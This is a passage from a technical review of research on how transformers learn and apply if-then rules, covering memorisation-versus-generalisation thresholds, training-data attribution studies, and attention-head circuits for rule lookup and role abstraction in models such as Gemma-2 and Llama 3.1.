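With small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose if training continued. For the 50-word vocabulary, it took about 6.5 times as long to rise as accuracy did. This resembles grokking, which usually shows up as a jump in test accuracy. Here, though, the models were already accurate on new prompts, and their accuracy hardly moved when the mechanism changed.

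A much smaller network, with 0.53 million parameters instead of 86 million, skipped the earlier stage. Its flip rate was 96% when it first became accurate, compared with 0% for the larger network, though it took longer to become accurate. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical solution. This supports the idea behind the first premise, that limited storage favours a shared routine, but implies that a larger model may need more varied data to get the same result.

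The late shift also happened without weight decay, a common training penalty that shrinks parameters and favours simpler solutions. Li and Webb did use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

They then removed features of the transformer that might help it learn rules. The flip rate was still 100% with separate feed-forward parameters for each position, or with the same matrix for queries, keys and values. It was about 90% with a different way of calculating attention. They also tried a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives all the words at once as one long list of numbers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

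This goes against the view that a network needs special machinery for variables. It doesn't quite contradict Webb and colleagues' earlier finding that such machinery helps when training examples are few, because Li and Webb's perceptron had millions of examples. The perceptron's task was also easier than real text because every example was in the same place in the prompt, so the network never had to find a rule at an unfamiliar position.

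### Memorising and generalising over time

A network trained on a fixed set of rules can learn to recognise each rule or learn a method that also works for rules outside the set. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared these possibilities using numerical tasks. Each task has a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The model is given up to sixteen pairs (x, y), where y is w · x plus noise, and learns to predict y for a new x.

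If training includes M hidden vectors, the best memorising method estimates w by averaging them with weights that depend on how well they fit the examples:

estimate = Σ weight(i) · w(i), where weight(i) ∝ exp(−Σ (y − w(i) · x)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The general method, ridge regression, estimates w from the examples and a broad assumption about which vectors are likely, without using a list of known vectors. It does worse than the memorising method on the training tasks but better on new tasks.

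Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data for each task brought the model closer to the memorising method below that threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. Weight decay lowered the threshold, while more layers or longer vectors raised it.

In 2025, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replaced this fixed threshold with one that depends on how long training lasts. In one of their tasks, coloured balls come from one of D urns, each with its own mixture of colours. A memorising predictor works out which known urn the balls come from, while a generalising predictor counts the colours so far. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the model's output as a weighted average of the two predictions. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

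γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors, estimated from the compressed size of their code and data. The remaining three numbers, α, β and γ, are fitted to the model's behaviour.

At first N is small, so the second term dominates and the model generalises. As N grows, the memorising predictor's lower loss matters more, and the model can lose its ability to handle new tasks. Adding tasks delays this change by increasing K_M, because the memorising predictor has to store them all. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would make the change happen at four times the N, provided ΔL stayed the same.

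The formula fits the models' predictions very closely across three kinds of task. It also led Wurgaft and colleagues to dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' conclusions. Wurgaft's group found that even with many tasks, models slowly move towards memorising as training continues. This change may take extremely long if the two predictors give nearly the same answers, since ΔL is then close to zero. Wider networks have a smaller complexity penalty and memorise more.

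Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside the network to explain such thresholds. Their two-layer transformers predict sequences in which the probabilities of the next state depend on the current one. A general solution uses an induction head to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself. A memorising solution pools information from the whole sequence, identifies which known process produced it, and retrieves that process's probabilities from the parameters. These are different circuits, and there are two thresholds for the number of processes:

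| Processes in training | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below the first threshold | Memorises before it learns the full general solution |
| Between the thresholds | Learns the general solution, then replaces it by memorising |
| Above the second threshold | Keeps the general solution |

The first threshold depends on which circuit forms sooner. The general circuit takes the same time to form regardless of the number of processes, as long as there are enough for it to form first. The second threshold depends on how many processes the network can reliably encode and retrieve. As the number of processes approaches this threshold, the network takes longer to start memorising. Gibson and colleagues infer from the way this time grows that the general solution lasts indefinitely above the threshold.

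In these experiments, long training moves a network away from the general solution, whereas in Li and Webb's it moved the network towards one. The difference probably depends on how well the alternative to the general solution predicts the training data. Memorising the urns or processes gives better predictions than the general solution, so training always favours it to some degree. In Li and Webb's small-vocabulary task, the statistical solution has no such advantage, because it and the later solution both solve nearly every puzzle.

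Natural conditionals have features of both cases. Stored associations help with a rule about doors, which are often locked anyway, but not with a made-up rule about flugels. Even a model with a good template would therefore gain from storing what usually happens. This would be one reason for the content effects Bertolazzi and colleagues found, and more training wouldn't necessarily remove them.

### Exceptions and competing rules

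A language model has to learn particular facts as well as general methods. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a mathematical version of this problem. Each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow one fixed rule, but a fraction ε are set by coin toss, and the learner isn't told which. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.1, about 1,000 labels are set by coin toss, and about 500 of these contradict the rule.

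The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and recall the randomly labeled exceptions. Farné and colleagues show that a network with enough spare capacity can do both. Penalizing large weights can help it apply the rule but make it worse at recalling the exceptions. For one standard method, many versions of the learner can apply the rule as well as possible with the right penalty, but fewer can do so while recalling every exception. In an experiment with images, the features learned by deeper networks greatly reduced this conflict.

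The theory covers much simpler learners than language models, and the rule is a weighted sum, not a conditional. But it shows that a learner can both memorise and generalise, so finding that a model has memorised rules isn't evidence that it lacks a template.

Learning one rule can also affect how well a network learns another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences in which a rule determines each number from the previous two. One rule adds them and takes the remainder after dividing by 127. The researchers varied how many of the possible examples of each rule the network saw:

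| Share of rule 1's examples | Share of rule 2's examples | Result on new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Succeeds on rule 2 |
| 5% | 30% | Fails on rule 2 |
| 30% | None | Fails on rule 1 |
| 30% | 50% | Succeeds on rule 1 |

A small amount of data for one rule can therefore prevent a network from learning another, while a large amount can help. Something similar could happen with different kinds of conditional. A few examples of permissions ("If you have a ticket, you may enter") might interfere with learning conditionals about physical causes, while many might help a model learn what the two kinds have in common. Nobody seems to have tested this.

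The order of training also mattered. When the network had to infer the rule from the sequence, training on all the rules together never worked for more than four rules. The researchers taught a four-layer network ten rules by starting with two and adding the others one at a time. Joint training had therefore failed to find a solution that the network could represent, which is a clear counterexample to the general form of the third premise.

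A two-layer network learned ten rules together when a tag before each number identified the rule, compared with two when it had to infer the rule. A conditional in a prompt also states its rule, which should make the task easier. However, a conditional can state a rule that the model has never seen, whereas the network had practised every rule that the tags identified.

### How far a learned routine extends

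The fourth premise is that the routine works beyond the training data. Whether it does depends on what is new. Li and Webb reversed the roles of the tied words, so that A-words became B-words. Models failed this test when the vocabulary had 100 words, all of them tied. With a larger vocabulary, they passed even though no word had ever appeared in its new role. Tying words to roles therefore doesn't always prevent the routine from generalizing, perhaps because learning the role of each of thousands of words is harder than learning to compare them.

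These successes still involve words from the training vocabulary. Models have more trouble with symbols outside it. Lazić and colleagues found this in standard transformers they trained on if-then rules, using vocabularies of 150 to 9,600 symbols.

In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could combine operations it had learned. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to change the structure of sentences, for example by making them passive or turning them into questions. Some examples required two changes in a row. The model often came close to the right sentence but rarely got it exactly right when it hadn't seen the intermediate step, and it had trouble combining familiar changes in new pairs. The training set had only about 500 examples for each pair, so the result may reflect fine-tuning more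 than what a model could learn from a whole corpus. But it suggests that a model can learn to use p → q and q → r separately without being able to chain them.

In the same study, the distance between Pythia-410M's activations for a sentence and for its transformed version rose sharply after about 64,000 steps of the model's original training. This could mean that the model became sensitive to sentence structure quite late. But the distance would also rise if the activations became larger, so the increase isn't strong evidence of a new routine.

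### Would other sentences or program code do as well?

Even if varied data produces a template, the variety may not have to come from if-then sentences. Other text has some of the same structure:

| Text | What it has in common with the conditional | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the lamp is red, the door is locked. | A red lamp supports the same conclusion. | It suggests a repeated pattern. |
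| The door is locked because the lamp is red. | It links the same two clauses. | It says that both are true, so there is no condition to check. |
| `if lamp == "red": lock(door)` | The result depends on a condition. | It is an instruction, which can't be true or false. |

Code and sentences with "whenever" both give a model practice in making a result depend on a condition. Sentences with "because" mostly show which things go together, so a model trained only on them might learn many separate rules about lamps and doors without learning what to do when the lamp is green.

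The most direct way to find out which training sentences matter is to remove some and train the model again. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls this filtered-corpus training. A model that handles a construction after training on no examples of it must have learned it from something else. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) removed only 0.22% of sentences from one corpus to test one grammatical construction and 0.067% to test another.

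Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, combined filtering with a search for the sentences that teach a construction indirectly. They studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as subject-verb agreement, in models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they used influence functions to estimate how much each training sentence contributed to the model's behaviour. They then selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the corpus.

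Retraining without these 60,000 sentences of indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than retraining without a similar random set, for every pattern and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing another pattern's indirect evidence typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the sentences helped with their own pattern in particular. They often shared part of that pattern's structure. For the five patterns common enough to compare, removing the indirect evidence also reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern.

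If conditionals are similar, sentences with "whenever", "unless" or "provided that" could teach a model much of what it needs to handle "if". But choosing the grammatical sentence in a pair is a different task from drawing a conclusion. No study seems to have removed if-then sentences from a corpus and tested the reasoning of a model trained on the rest.

Studies that trace reasoning to training data provide some evidence that code helps models learn to reason. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that documents that influence a model's answer to one mathematical question tend to influence its answers to others that need the same procedure. Code was strongly over-represented among the influential documents. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one source of training data at a time and found that code helped with mathematics more than mathematical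 text helped with code. Leaving out a large collection of educational web pages hurt performance on both the most. None of these results isolates the effect of conditional statements, because code also contains loops, definitions and a great deal of repetition.

Repetitive text can help a model learn to copy earlier words, which is only one part of a template for conditional reasoning. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads, which find and copy earlier words, in small Pythia models to the text that contributed most to them. The top examples included XML, LaTeX, code and meaningless repeated strings. Removing up to 10% of the training samples, chosen for their influence, delayed the heads or held them back, while removing random samples had almost no effect. Duplicating the influential samples made the heads form sooner. With either change, the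 heads eventually reached about the same strength. A model can therefore learn to find and copy earlier words from text that contains no conditionals.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether practice with formal conditionals carries over to language. Before training on ordinary text, one of their models learned to continue logical derivations that used 247 kinds of inference, including modus ponens and modus tollens. The symbols changed between copies of the same derivation, so the model couldn't rely on particular ones. The researchers then discarded the vectors for the logical symbols, kept the layers between input and output, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of web text. They compared it with three others:

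| First stage of training | Final accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|
| Logical derivations | 87.4% |
| Sequences of matching brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and similar procedures | 76.8% |

The model trained on logic first also reached 80% accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than the model with no first stage. Something in its layers was useful with a completely new vocabulary, as we would expect from a routine that doesn't depend on particular words. However, the 17 tasks, which involved things like word forms, string operations and reading comprehension, didn't test conditionals directly. The derivations also included inferences with "or", "all" and equality, so the benefit may have little to do with "if".

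A more specific experiment could remove if-then sentences from one corpus, sentences with "whenever" and "unless" from another, conditional statements in code from a third, and all of these from a fourth. Each corpus would need a control with the same number of random sentences removed. Sentences with "asked if" could stay, as in the earlier design, so that every model still learned the word "if". The researcher would then train a model on each corpus, give it a few examples of if-then reasoning, and test it on new ones. If the first model quickly caught up with its control and the fourth didn't, the first model would have learned the routine from the other constructions and would only have learned to use it for "if" from the examples.

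## How models apply a conditional given in the prompt

To apply a conditional from the prompt, a model has to find it, compare its antecedent with the facts, and move the consequent to the position where the model gives its answer. Researchers have described these steps in most detail for tiny transformers trained on rules made of letters, and have found similar steps in pretrained models with up to about 30 billion parameters. In both cases, attention heads seem to perform most of the computation.

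### Induction heads

Suppose "fish chair" occurs early in a text and "fish" occurs again later. The word an induction head has to find ("fish") and the word it has to copy ("chair") are in different positions, so it needs help from a head in an earlier layer:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at each position copies the previous word. The vector at "chair" now also contains the information that "fish" came just before.
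2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "fish" looks for a position whose previous word was "fish". It finds "chair" and copies that word to the current position.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes the 2022 work by Olsson and colleagues that made induction heads well known. They gave six lines of evidence that these heads are a main mechanism of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. One is that the heads form at the point in training when in-context learning sharply improves.

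### Completing a rule and chaining it to the next

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara trained a very small transformer to reason with rules like A>B, where ">" means "implies". Each prompt has five rules in random order and a question, such as whether A>F follows from them. The model first writes out the chain of rules that starts from A, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no.

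The model has two layers with one attention head each, no feed-forward networks, and 144,384 parameters. It learned from 3,072 of about 469 billion possible examples. Its accuracy on unseen examples was close to 100%, counting an answer as right only if every symbol was right. But only about 20% of training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data, compared with 80% for a larger network.

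The prompts use 20 letters, which allow only 380 different rules, so each rule must have appeared about 40 times in training. But A leads to B in one prompt and to K in the next, so memorising the rules would not have helped, and the model has to read them from each prompt.

For example, a shortened prompt contains two rules, A>B and B>C, and the question of whether A>C follows. The model should write "A>B,B>C-1".

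| Written so far | What the first layer copies | What the second layer looks for | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A> | Each antecedent in the prompt to its consequent, and the A just written to ">" | A consequent that A has been copied to | B |
| A>B, | The B just written to the comma | A rule that starts with B | B |
| A>B,B> | The B just written to ">" | A consequent that B has been copied to | C |
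| A>B,B>C- | The C in the question to "-" | A C among the consequents written so far | 1 |

In the first and third rows, the model completes a rule, and in the second it chains one rule to the next. Both operations work much like an induction head. In the second row, the model must not match the B at the end of A>B, because the chain would then seem to continue even if no rule started with B.

The model can tell the two Bs apart because every rule has a fixed position in the prompt. An antecedent is always in one of five places and two places before its consequent, so the first layer can copy from two places back, whichever of the 20 letters fill the two roles. The circuit works only in this format, because rules such as "B if A", or antecedents of several words, would put the letters in the wrong places.

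Maltoni and Ferrara inferred this circuit from attention patterns and decoded vectors, without changing any activations to test it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites studies that greatly altered attention patterns without changing a model's predictions, so a pattern alone is weak evidence that a head matters. This is less of a problem here, because a network with one head per layer has few other ways to move information between positions. The pattern was also very consistent across 4,096 new examples, with the second-layer head giving the expected position 99.2% of its attention when completing rules and 99.8% when chaining them.

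The model also learned the steps at different times. In one training run, it could complete and chain all the rules after 50 passes through the data, but only about 55% of its verdicts were right. It learned to give the right verdict about 15 passes later.

This circuit doesn't depend on ">" meaning "implies". The training data contains no other way of linking two letters, so the model doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a conditional from, say, "A or B". In a second task, a model reads a list of parent-child links in a tree diagram and has to write the path between the top and one of the lowest points. When the path ran upward, a two-layer network like the first one reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the data and formed similar circuits. The circuit is closest to the better copier in the toy vocabulary, with a position check added. It can follow any relation that leads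 from one item to the next.

### Chaining without written steps

The task is much easier when the model writes out the chain, because it can then read each rule it has written. When Maltoni and Ferrara asked for only the verdict, even a six-layer network trained on 150,000 examples just memorised them, and its accuracy on new examples was close to chance.

In an earlier version of the data, a small network did learn to give the verdict at once, but it did so by counting the distinct letters in the prompt. Prompts whose answer was "no" contained one more distinct letter than the others. The network's test score would have looked like evidence of logical reasoning to anyone who didn't examine the network.

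A network can sometimes chain links internally. To write a path down a tree, it must work out the whole route before writing the first point, because a wrong turn at the top leads to the wrong place. A six-layer network learned to do this with 99.9% accuracy, while a two-layer network reached only 54%. The six-layer network uses induction heads to trace the route from the bottom to the top, one link per layer. For paths longer than six links, it seems to find several pieces of the route at the same time and join them in the last layers.

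These results suggest that a model can have a routine for applying one conditional and still fail to chain several, because it has too few layers or because its training didn't require chaining.

### Four kinds of head in pretrained models

Pretrained models are harder to take apart, since they have far more heads and have learned from all kinds of text. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, in *A Implies B*, studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B using problems like this one:

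- **Rules:** K or L implies M. N implies P.
- **Facts:** K is true. L is false. N is true.
- **Question:** What is the truth value of M?

The rules use "implies" and never "if". The prompt begins with a few solved problems, so the model answers with a short proof, such as "K is true. K or L implies M; M True." If the question is about P, the proof starts with N instead of K.

Gemma-2-9B gave the right proof and conclusion about 83% of the time, and Mistral about 70%, on problems where the longer rule always contained "or". Gemma-2-27B scored 86% on a harder version that also used "and". Mistral's errors were mostly with "or", and it was right 96% of the time when the question was about a simple rule like "N implies P".

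The researchers concentrated on the first letter of the proof. To write K, the model must already have found the right rule and the right fact. They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular component. They did this with activation patching, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the letter in the question (M or P) and copying the output of one head from the P run into the M run. If the model's preference moves from K towards N, that head carries information about the question that the model uses.

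They found 13 important heads of four kinds in Gemma-2-9B. The table gives an example of each kind, with its layer and its number within the layer. The attention figures are averages and leave out the solved problems.

| Kind of head | Heads | Example | What the example does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | (19, 11) | At the letter in the question, it gives over 85% of its attention to the consequent of the right rule |
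| Rule-moving | 3 | (23, 6) | At the colon before the answer, it gives about half its attention to the letter in the question and copies information about the rule from there |
| Fact-processing | 4 | (26, 12) | At the same colon, it gives about 60% of its attention to the sentence with the right fact |
| Decision | 2 | (30, 9) | It gives about 80% of its attention to the letter that should start the proof |

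To check whether these heads are enough, the researchers let only some of the heads run normally and fixed all the others at their outputs from the other prompt. They then calculated

recovery = Δ(only the chosen heads run normally) ÷ Δ(the whole model runs normally)

where Δ is the score the model gives the right first letter minus the score it gives the other one. A recovery of 100% means the chosen heads fully restore the normal preference, and −100% means the model prefers the wrong letter just as strongly.

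| Heads that run normally | Recovery |
|---|---|
| None | −100% |
| All 13 | 94% |
| All except the rule-locating heads | −97% |
| All except the rule-moving heads | −40% |
| All except the fact-processing heads | 17% |
| All except the decision heads | −111% |

Another test supports the description of the rule-locating heads. Swapping the two rules changes their positions but not the answer. The researchers replaced the keys, which heads use to decide where to attend, with keys from a prompt that had the rules in the other order. Replacing the keys of the rule-locating heads reduced the preference for the right letter the most, as we would expect if these heads look up the rule.

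Maltoni and Ferrara's small model starts from an antecedent and looks for what follows. Gemma-2-9B works in the opposite direction. It starts from the letter in the question, finds the rule that has that letter as its consequent, and only then looks for the facts. It does little of this before it reaches the question. Both are legitimate ways to use a conditional, but a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

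### What the four kinds of head leave out

The first letter of the proof tests only part of applying a conditional. If the question is about P, the proof should start with N whether the model writes "N is true" or "N is false". For a simple rule, the model can therefore get the first letter right without checking whether the antecedent holds. Only the rules with "or" and "and" make the first letter depend on the facts. The step from a true antecedent to a true consequent comes later in the proof, and the main analysis doesn't cover it. However, Hong and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B and Mistral reuse the rule-locating and decision heads when they write out the rule.

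Both prompts also contain the word "implies" in the same places, so patching between them couldn't find a head that distinguishes "N implies P" from "N or P". The 13 heads could all belong to a routine that finds the sentence about a given letter, regardless of its meaning.

Hong and colleagues came closest to testing logical words when they changed "or" to "and" in the prompt for Gemma-2-27B and kept everything else the same. They found heads, including head (23, 13), that attend to these two words and affect the answer. They didn't see such heads in the smaller Gemma, but they also didn't test it on the version with "and". At least one pretrained model therefore has components that respond to the logical structure of an antecedent. No similar experiment replaced "implies" with another word.

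### Small models with less separate parts

Hong and colleagues also trained small transformers only on a longer version of these problems, in which the model has to combine two rules. A network with three layers and three attention heads per layer solved all the test problems, but its parts were less separate than Gemma's.

If the question is about the simple chain of rules, the second layer already contains the first letter of the answer, which a probe could read with over 97% accuracy, and the third layer only moves it to the right position. If the question is about the chain with "or" or "and", the first two layers produce only a partial answer, and the third layer computes the rest. A direction in the second layer's output determines which of these the third layer does.

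Subtracting this direction on questions about the simple chain made the model give the right first letter for the other chain. Adding it on questions about the other chain changed the third layer's attention as expected, but in more than 90% of cases the first letter was wrong for the simple chain, because the second layer had not prepared that answer.

The small network therefore handles the two kinds of rule in partly different ways, although it learned only from logic problems. Gemma-2-9B uses the same rule-locating heads for both kinds, which is more like a shared template. Mistral is similar, except that one of its rule-moving heads works only when the question is about the simple rule.

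The variety of ordinary text might explain this difference, since it would favour parts that are useful in many kinds of prompt. But a three-layer network also cannot perform four steps in four successive layers, so it has to combine some of them. An experiment would have to vary the training data and the number of layers separately to find out which matters more.

### Matching conditions during written reasoning

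*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied five models as they wrote out longer chains of reasoning. At each step, a model chooses a known fact, decides whether the rule it needs has a second condition, and chooses the rule. The models' next-token predictions were least certain at these three choices.

After changing a fact or rule in the prompt, the researchers looked for heads that could restore the right answer for each choice. About 3% of heads (30 of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B) were enough to restore nearly all of the preference for the right fact or rule, and 60–85% of the preference for stopping at the right number of facts. The heads that compare a rule's conditions with the known facts are in the middle layers, before the heads that choose a rule. This comparison is close to testing whether an antecedent holds,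 a test that was missing from the first letter of Hong and colleagues' simple rules.

Switching off the most important heads for all three choices, again about 3% of the total, reduced the share of correct reasoning steps to nearly zero. The models still wrote in the right format, but the steps made no sense. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did much less damage.

The researchers found these heads using letters, but the heads were also necessary for ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two sets of problems written in sentences. This is evidence that the heads aren't tied to particular symbols. Switching them off also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though by less. Some of the drop in scores may come from the method, because setting a head's output to zero can disturb the model in unrelated ways. The heads may also do something more general than deduction,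 such as finding relevant information in the prompt.

### Facts, then the expression, then the query

Similar stages appear with other kinds of logical problem. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B on 11 types of rule. These are laws about "and", "or" and "not", such as the law that two negations cancel out, and none is a conditional. A typical prompt states that G is true and H is false, defines J as "not G or not H", and asks for the value of J.

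The researchers divided each prompt into the facts, the expression and the query. Working one layer at a time, they replaced the activations for one part with the average over the whole prompt, which removes most of the information specific to that part. They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer. The reduction was largest for the facts in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late layers.

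Once later positions have copied the relevant information from a part of the prompt, replacing that part's activations should do little harm. The order therefore indicates roughly when the model stops depending on each part. When the prompt ends with the query, the query is expected to matter last, since the answer comes from the final position. A second version of the prompts is more informative because it places the query before the facts. With these prompts, the stages came in the same order in all four models, though over a narrower range of layers, so they don't simply follow the order of the text.

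Restoring the original fact in late layers had a larger effect on the answer for harder types of rule, with an average correlation of about 0.45. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models keep using the facts in later layers when they can't fit everything they need into a single pass from facts to answer.

The analysis includes only problems that a model answered correctly both in their original form and after the researchers changed a fact so that the right answer was reversed. With the facts first, the share of problems that met this condition was:

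| Model | Both versions right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |

A model that guessed between "true" and "false" would get both versions of a problem right about 25% of the time. Many of the problems kept for Llama and Mistral may be lucky guesses, which weakens the evidence that all four models reason in the same way. Removing particular heads also gave less clear results in these two models. In Qwen3, removing heads with an identified role did much more damage than removing others. In Mistral, removing random heads was also very harmful, and in Llama the different roles were hard to tell apart.

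### Conditionals and statements with "all"

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports that models process statements like "If something is blue, it is nice" very differently from statements like "All blue things are nice". If a model used one routine for every general rule, it should process the two in much the same way.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on logic problems whose answers were true, false or unknown. They then changed the activation of a single word in the prompt. In a rule like "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the activation for "happy" with the one for "great" from another prompt, and asked whether Dave is great. For statements with "all", such as "All blue things are nice", they replaced the activation for "nice" with the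 one for "great" and asked whether all blue things are great.

With conditionals, when the researchers made the swap in the first layer, GPT-2 gave the answer that fits the new word about 50% of the time. From layer 6 onward, it did so only about 5% of the time. The other two models started at 25–30%, and their rates also fell in the early layers. This suggests that the models read the consequent in early layers and later use a copy of it stored elsewhere. With "all" statements, the rate never fell much below 40% in any layer. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models access an "all" statement repeatedly throughout the network.

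This conclusion is doubtful. No attention head can read the replaced word after the last layer, so a swap there shouldn't change the answer to a question later in the prompt. If the rate there is still about 40%, the models probably give that answer about 40% of the time without any swap. For DeepSeek and Gemma, the rate was also the same in every layer, as we would expect if the swap had no effect in any of them.

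The two questions also require different steps. The model has to apply the rule to a fact about Dave to answer whether Dave is great, but it only has to compare the question with the statement to answer whether all blue things are great. A fairer test would make both questions about a particular thing, such as a blue cup. Chauhan and colleagues say it's hard to know whether their results concern reasoning or the processing of words in general.

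A separate experiment gives their view some support. When they replaced one layer's activations with another's, the layers were less interchangeable for conditionals than for "all" statements. They suggest this may be because conditionals are more difficult for the models.

### One template or a common way of reading prompts?

To answer the prompt "The red box holds a key. The blue box holds a coin. What does the blue box hold?", a model has to find the sentence about the blue box, bring information from it to the end of the prompt, and choose the answer. The prompt contains no rules, but these steps are very similar to locating a rule, moving it and deciding. We would therefore expect to find the same stages for many types of rule even in a model with no template for conditionals. Chen and colleagues found a regular order of stages using problems with no conditionals, which makes this explanation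 more likely.

A general way of looking things up would still be an important part of a template, because any routine that applies conditionals has to find the right one. The rule-locating heads in Gemma-2-9B do this for rules of two different forms. But these studies haven't found a component that makes the model treat a conditional as a conditional.

Patching between two prompts that differ only in the logical word could reveal such a part:

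- N implies P. N is true. Is P true?
- N or P. N is true. Is P true?

The answer to the first question is yes, but we can't tell the answer to the second. Attention heads that carry this difference would be responding to "implies" and not just to the letters. The researcher could then test whether the model uses one template or several narrow routines by checking whether the same heads matter, and whether swaps still work, across "If N, P", "P if N" and "P whenever N".

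Even a clear result might not apply to the strongest current systems, because most detailed studies of circuits use small models, narrow tasks or artificial problems, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Some steps may also be more general than others. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that the part that tests a condition works for different kinds of condition, but the part that routes the answer is tied to particular answer words.

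## Which parts of the process carry over to new words

The ABA and ABB repetition puzzles are the best evidence that pretrained models can represent roles separately from the words that fill them. The puzzles contain no "if", so they don't show which parts of applying a conditional work for any words.

### Heads that represent roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B two complete examples of a pattern and the first two words of a third. With "fish chair fish", "spoon cloud spoon" and "lamp river", for instance, the next word should be "lamp". The model was right 95% of the time, although the words were random and so gave no clue to the answer. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do most of the work:

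| Kind of head | Layers | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | At the second "spoon", finds the earlier "spoon" and records that it came first, which gives the word the role A |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | At the end of the prompt, looks back at the third word of each example and copies its role, A |
| Retrieval | Late | Finds the word with role A in the unfinished example and copies it, giving "lamp" |

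To test whether the early and middle heads represent roles, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

- **Base:** "fish chair fish", then "lamp river"
- **Source:** "chair fish fish", then "river lamp"

The base follows the ABA rule and the source follows ABB, but in both prompts the example ends in "fish" and the answer is "lamp". If a head represents only words, copying its output at the second "fish" from the source into the base should change nothing. If it represents roles, the model should complete the base by the ABB rule and answer "river", which is not the answer to either prompt. Copying the outputs of the early heads at this position, or of the middle heads at the end of the prompt, moved the model towards "river".

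Another pair of prompts kept the rule the same and reversed only the last two words. Here the late heads had the largest effect, as we would expect if they fetch the word itself. Disabling the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. When the researchers disabled random heads, they had to disable nearly all of them to get the same effect.

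The outputs of the early and middle heads still contain some information about the particular words. However, a probe trained to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of words was more than 98% accurate with a completely different set. Part of each output therefore represents the rule in the same way regardless of the words.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) tested whether models can use this part with new words. Wessel copied the outputs of symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on ABA puzzles from 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any words. In two smaller models, copying from a prompt with different words had less effect than copying from one with the same words: 69% as much in Gemma 2 2B and 52% as much in Qwen3 4B. A representation can therefore be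 fully independent of words in one model and only partly so in another.

To produce an answer, the model needs both the rule and a later step that turns the role into a word. Wessel averaged the outputs of important heads over many ABA puzzles and added an amplified version of that average to prompts with no examples. Gemma then followed the ABA rule 86% of the time, up from 1%, but only 13% of the time with its retrieval heads disabled.

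Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of head in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Four GPT-2 models did poorly on the puzzles and showed no clear sign of symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in letter-sequence puzzles and in verbal analogies, such as pairs of opposites. But heads important for the repetition puzzles were often unimportant for verbal analogies, so a model seems to repeat the same strategy with partly different heads. This looks more like several narrow templates than one general one. The strategy can also vary. Li and Webb's small models had symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule without the other two kinds.

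### Letters with no fixed meaning

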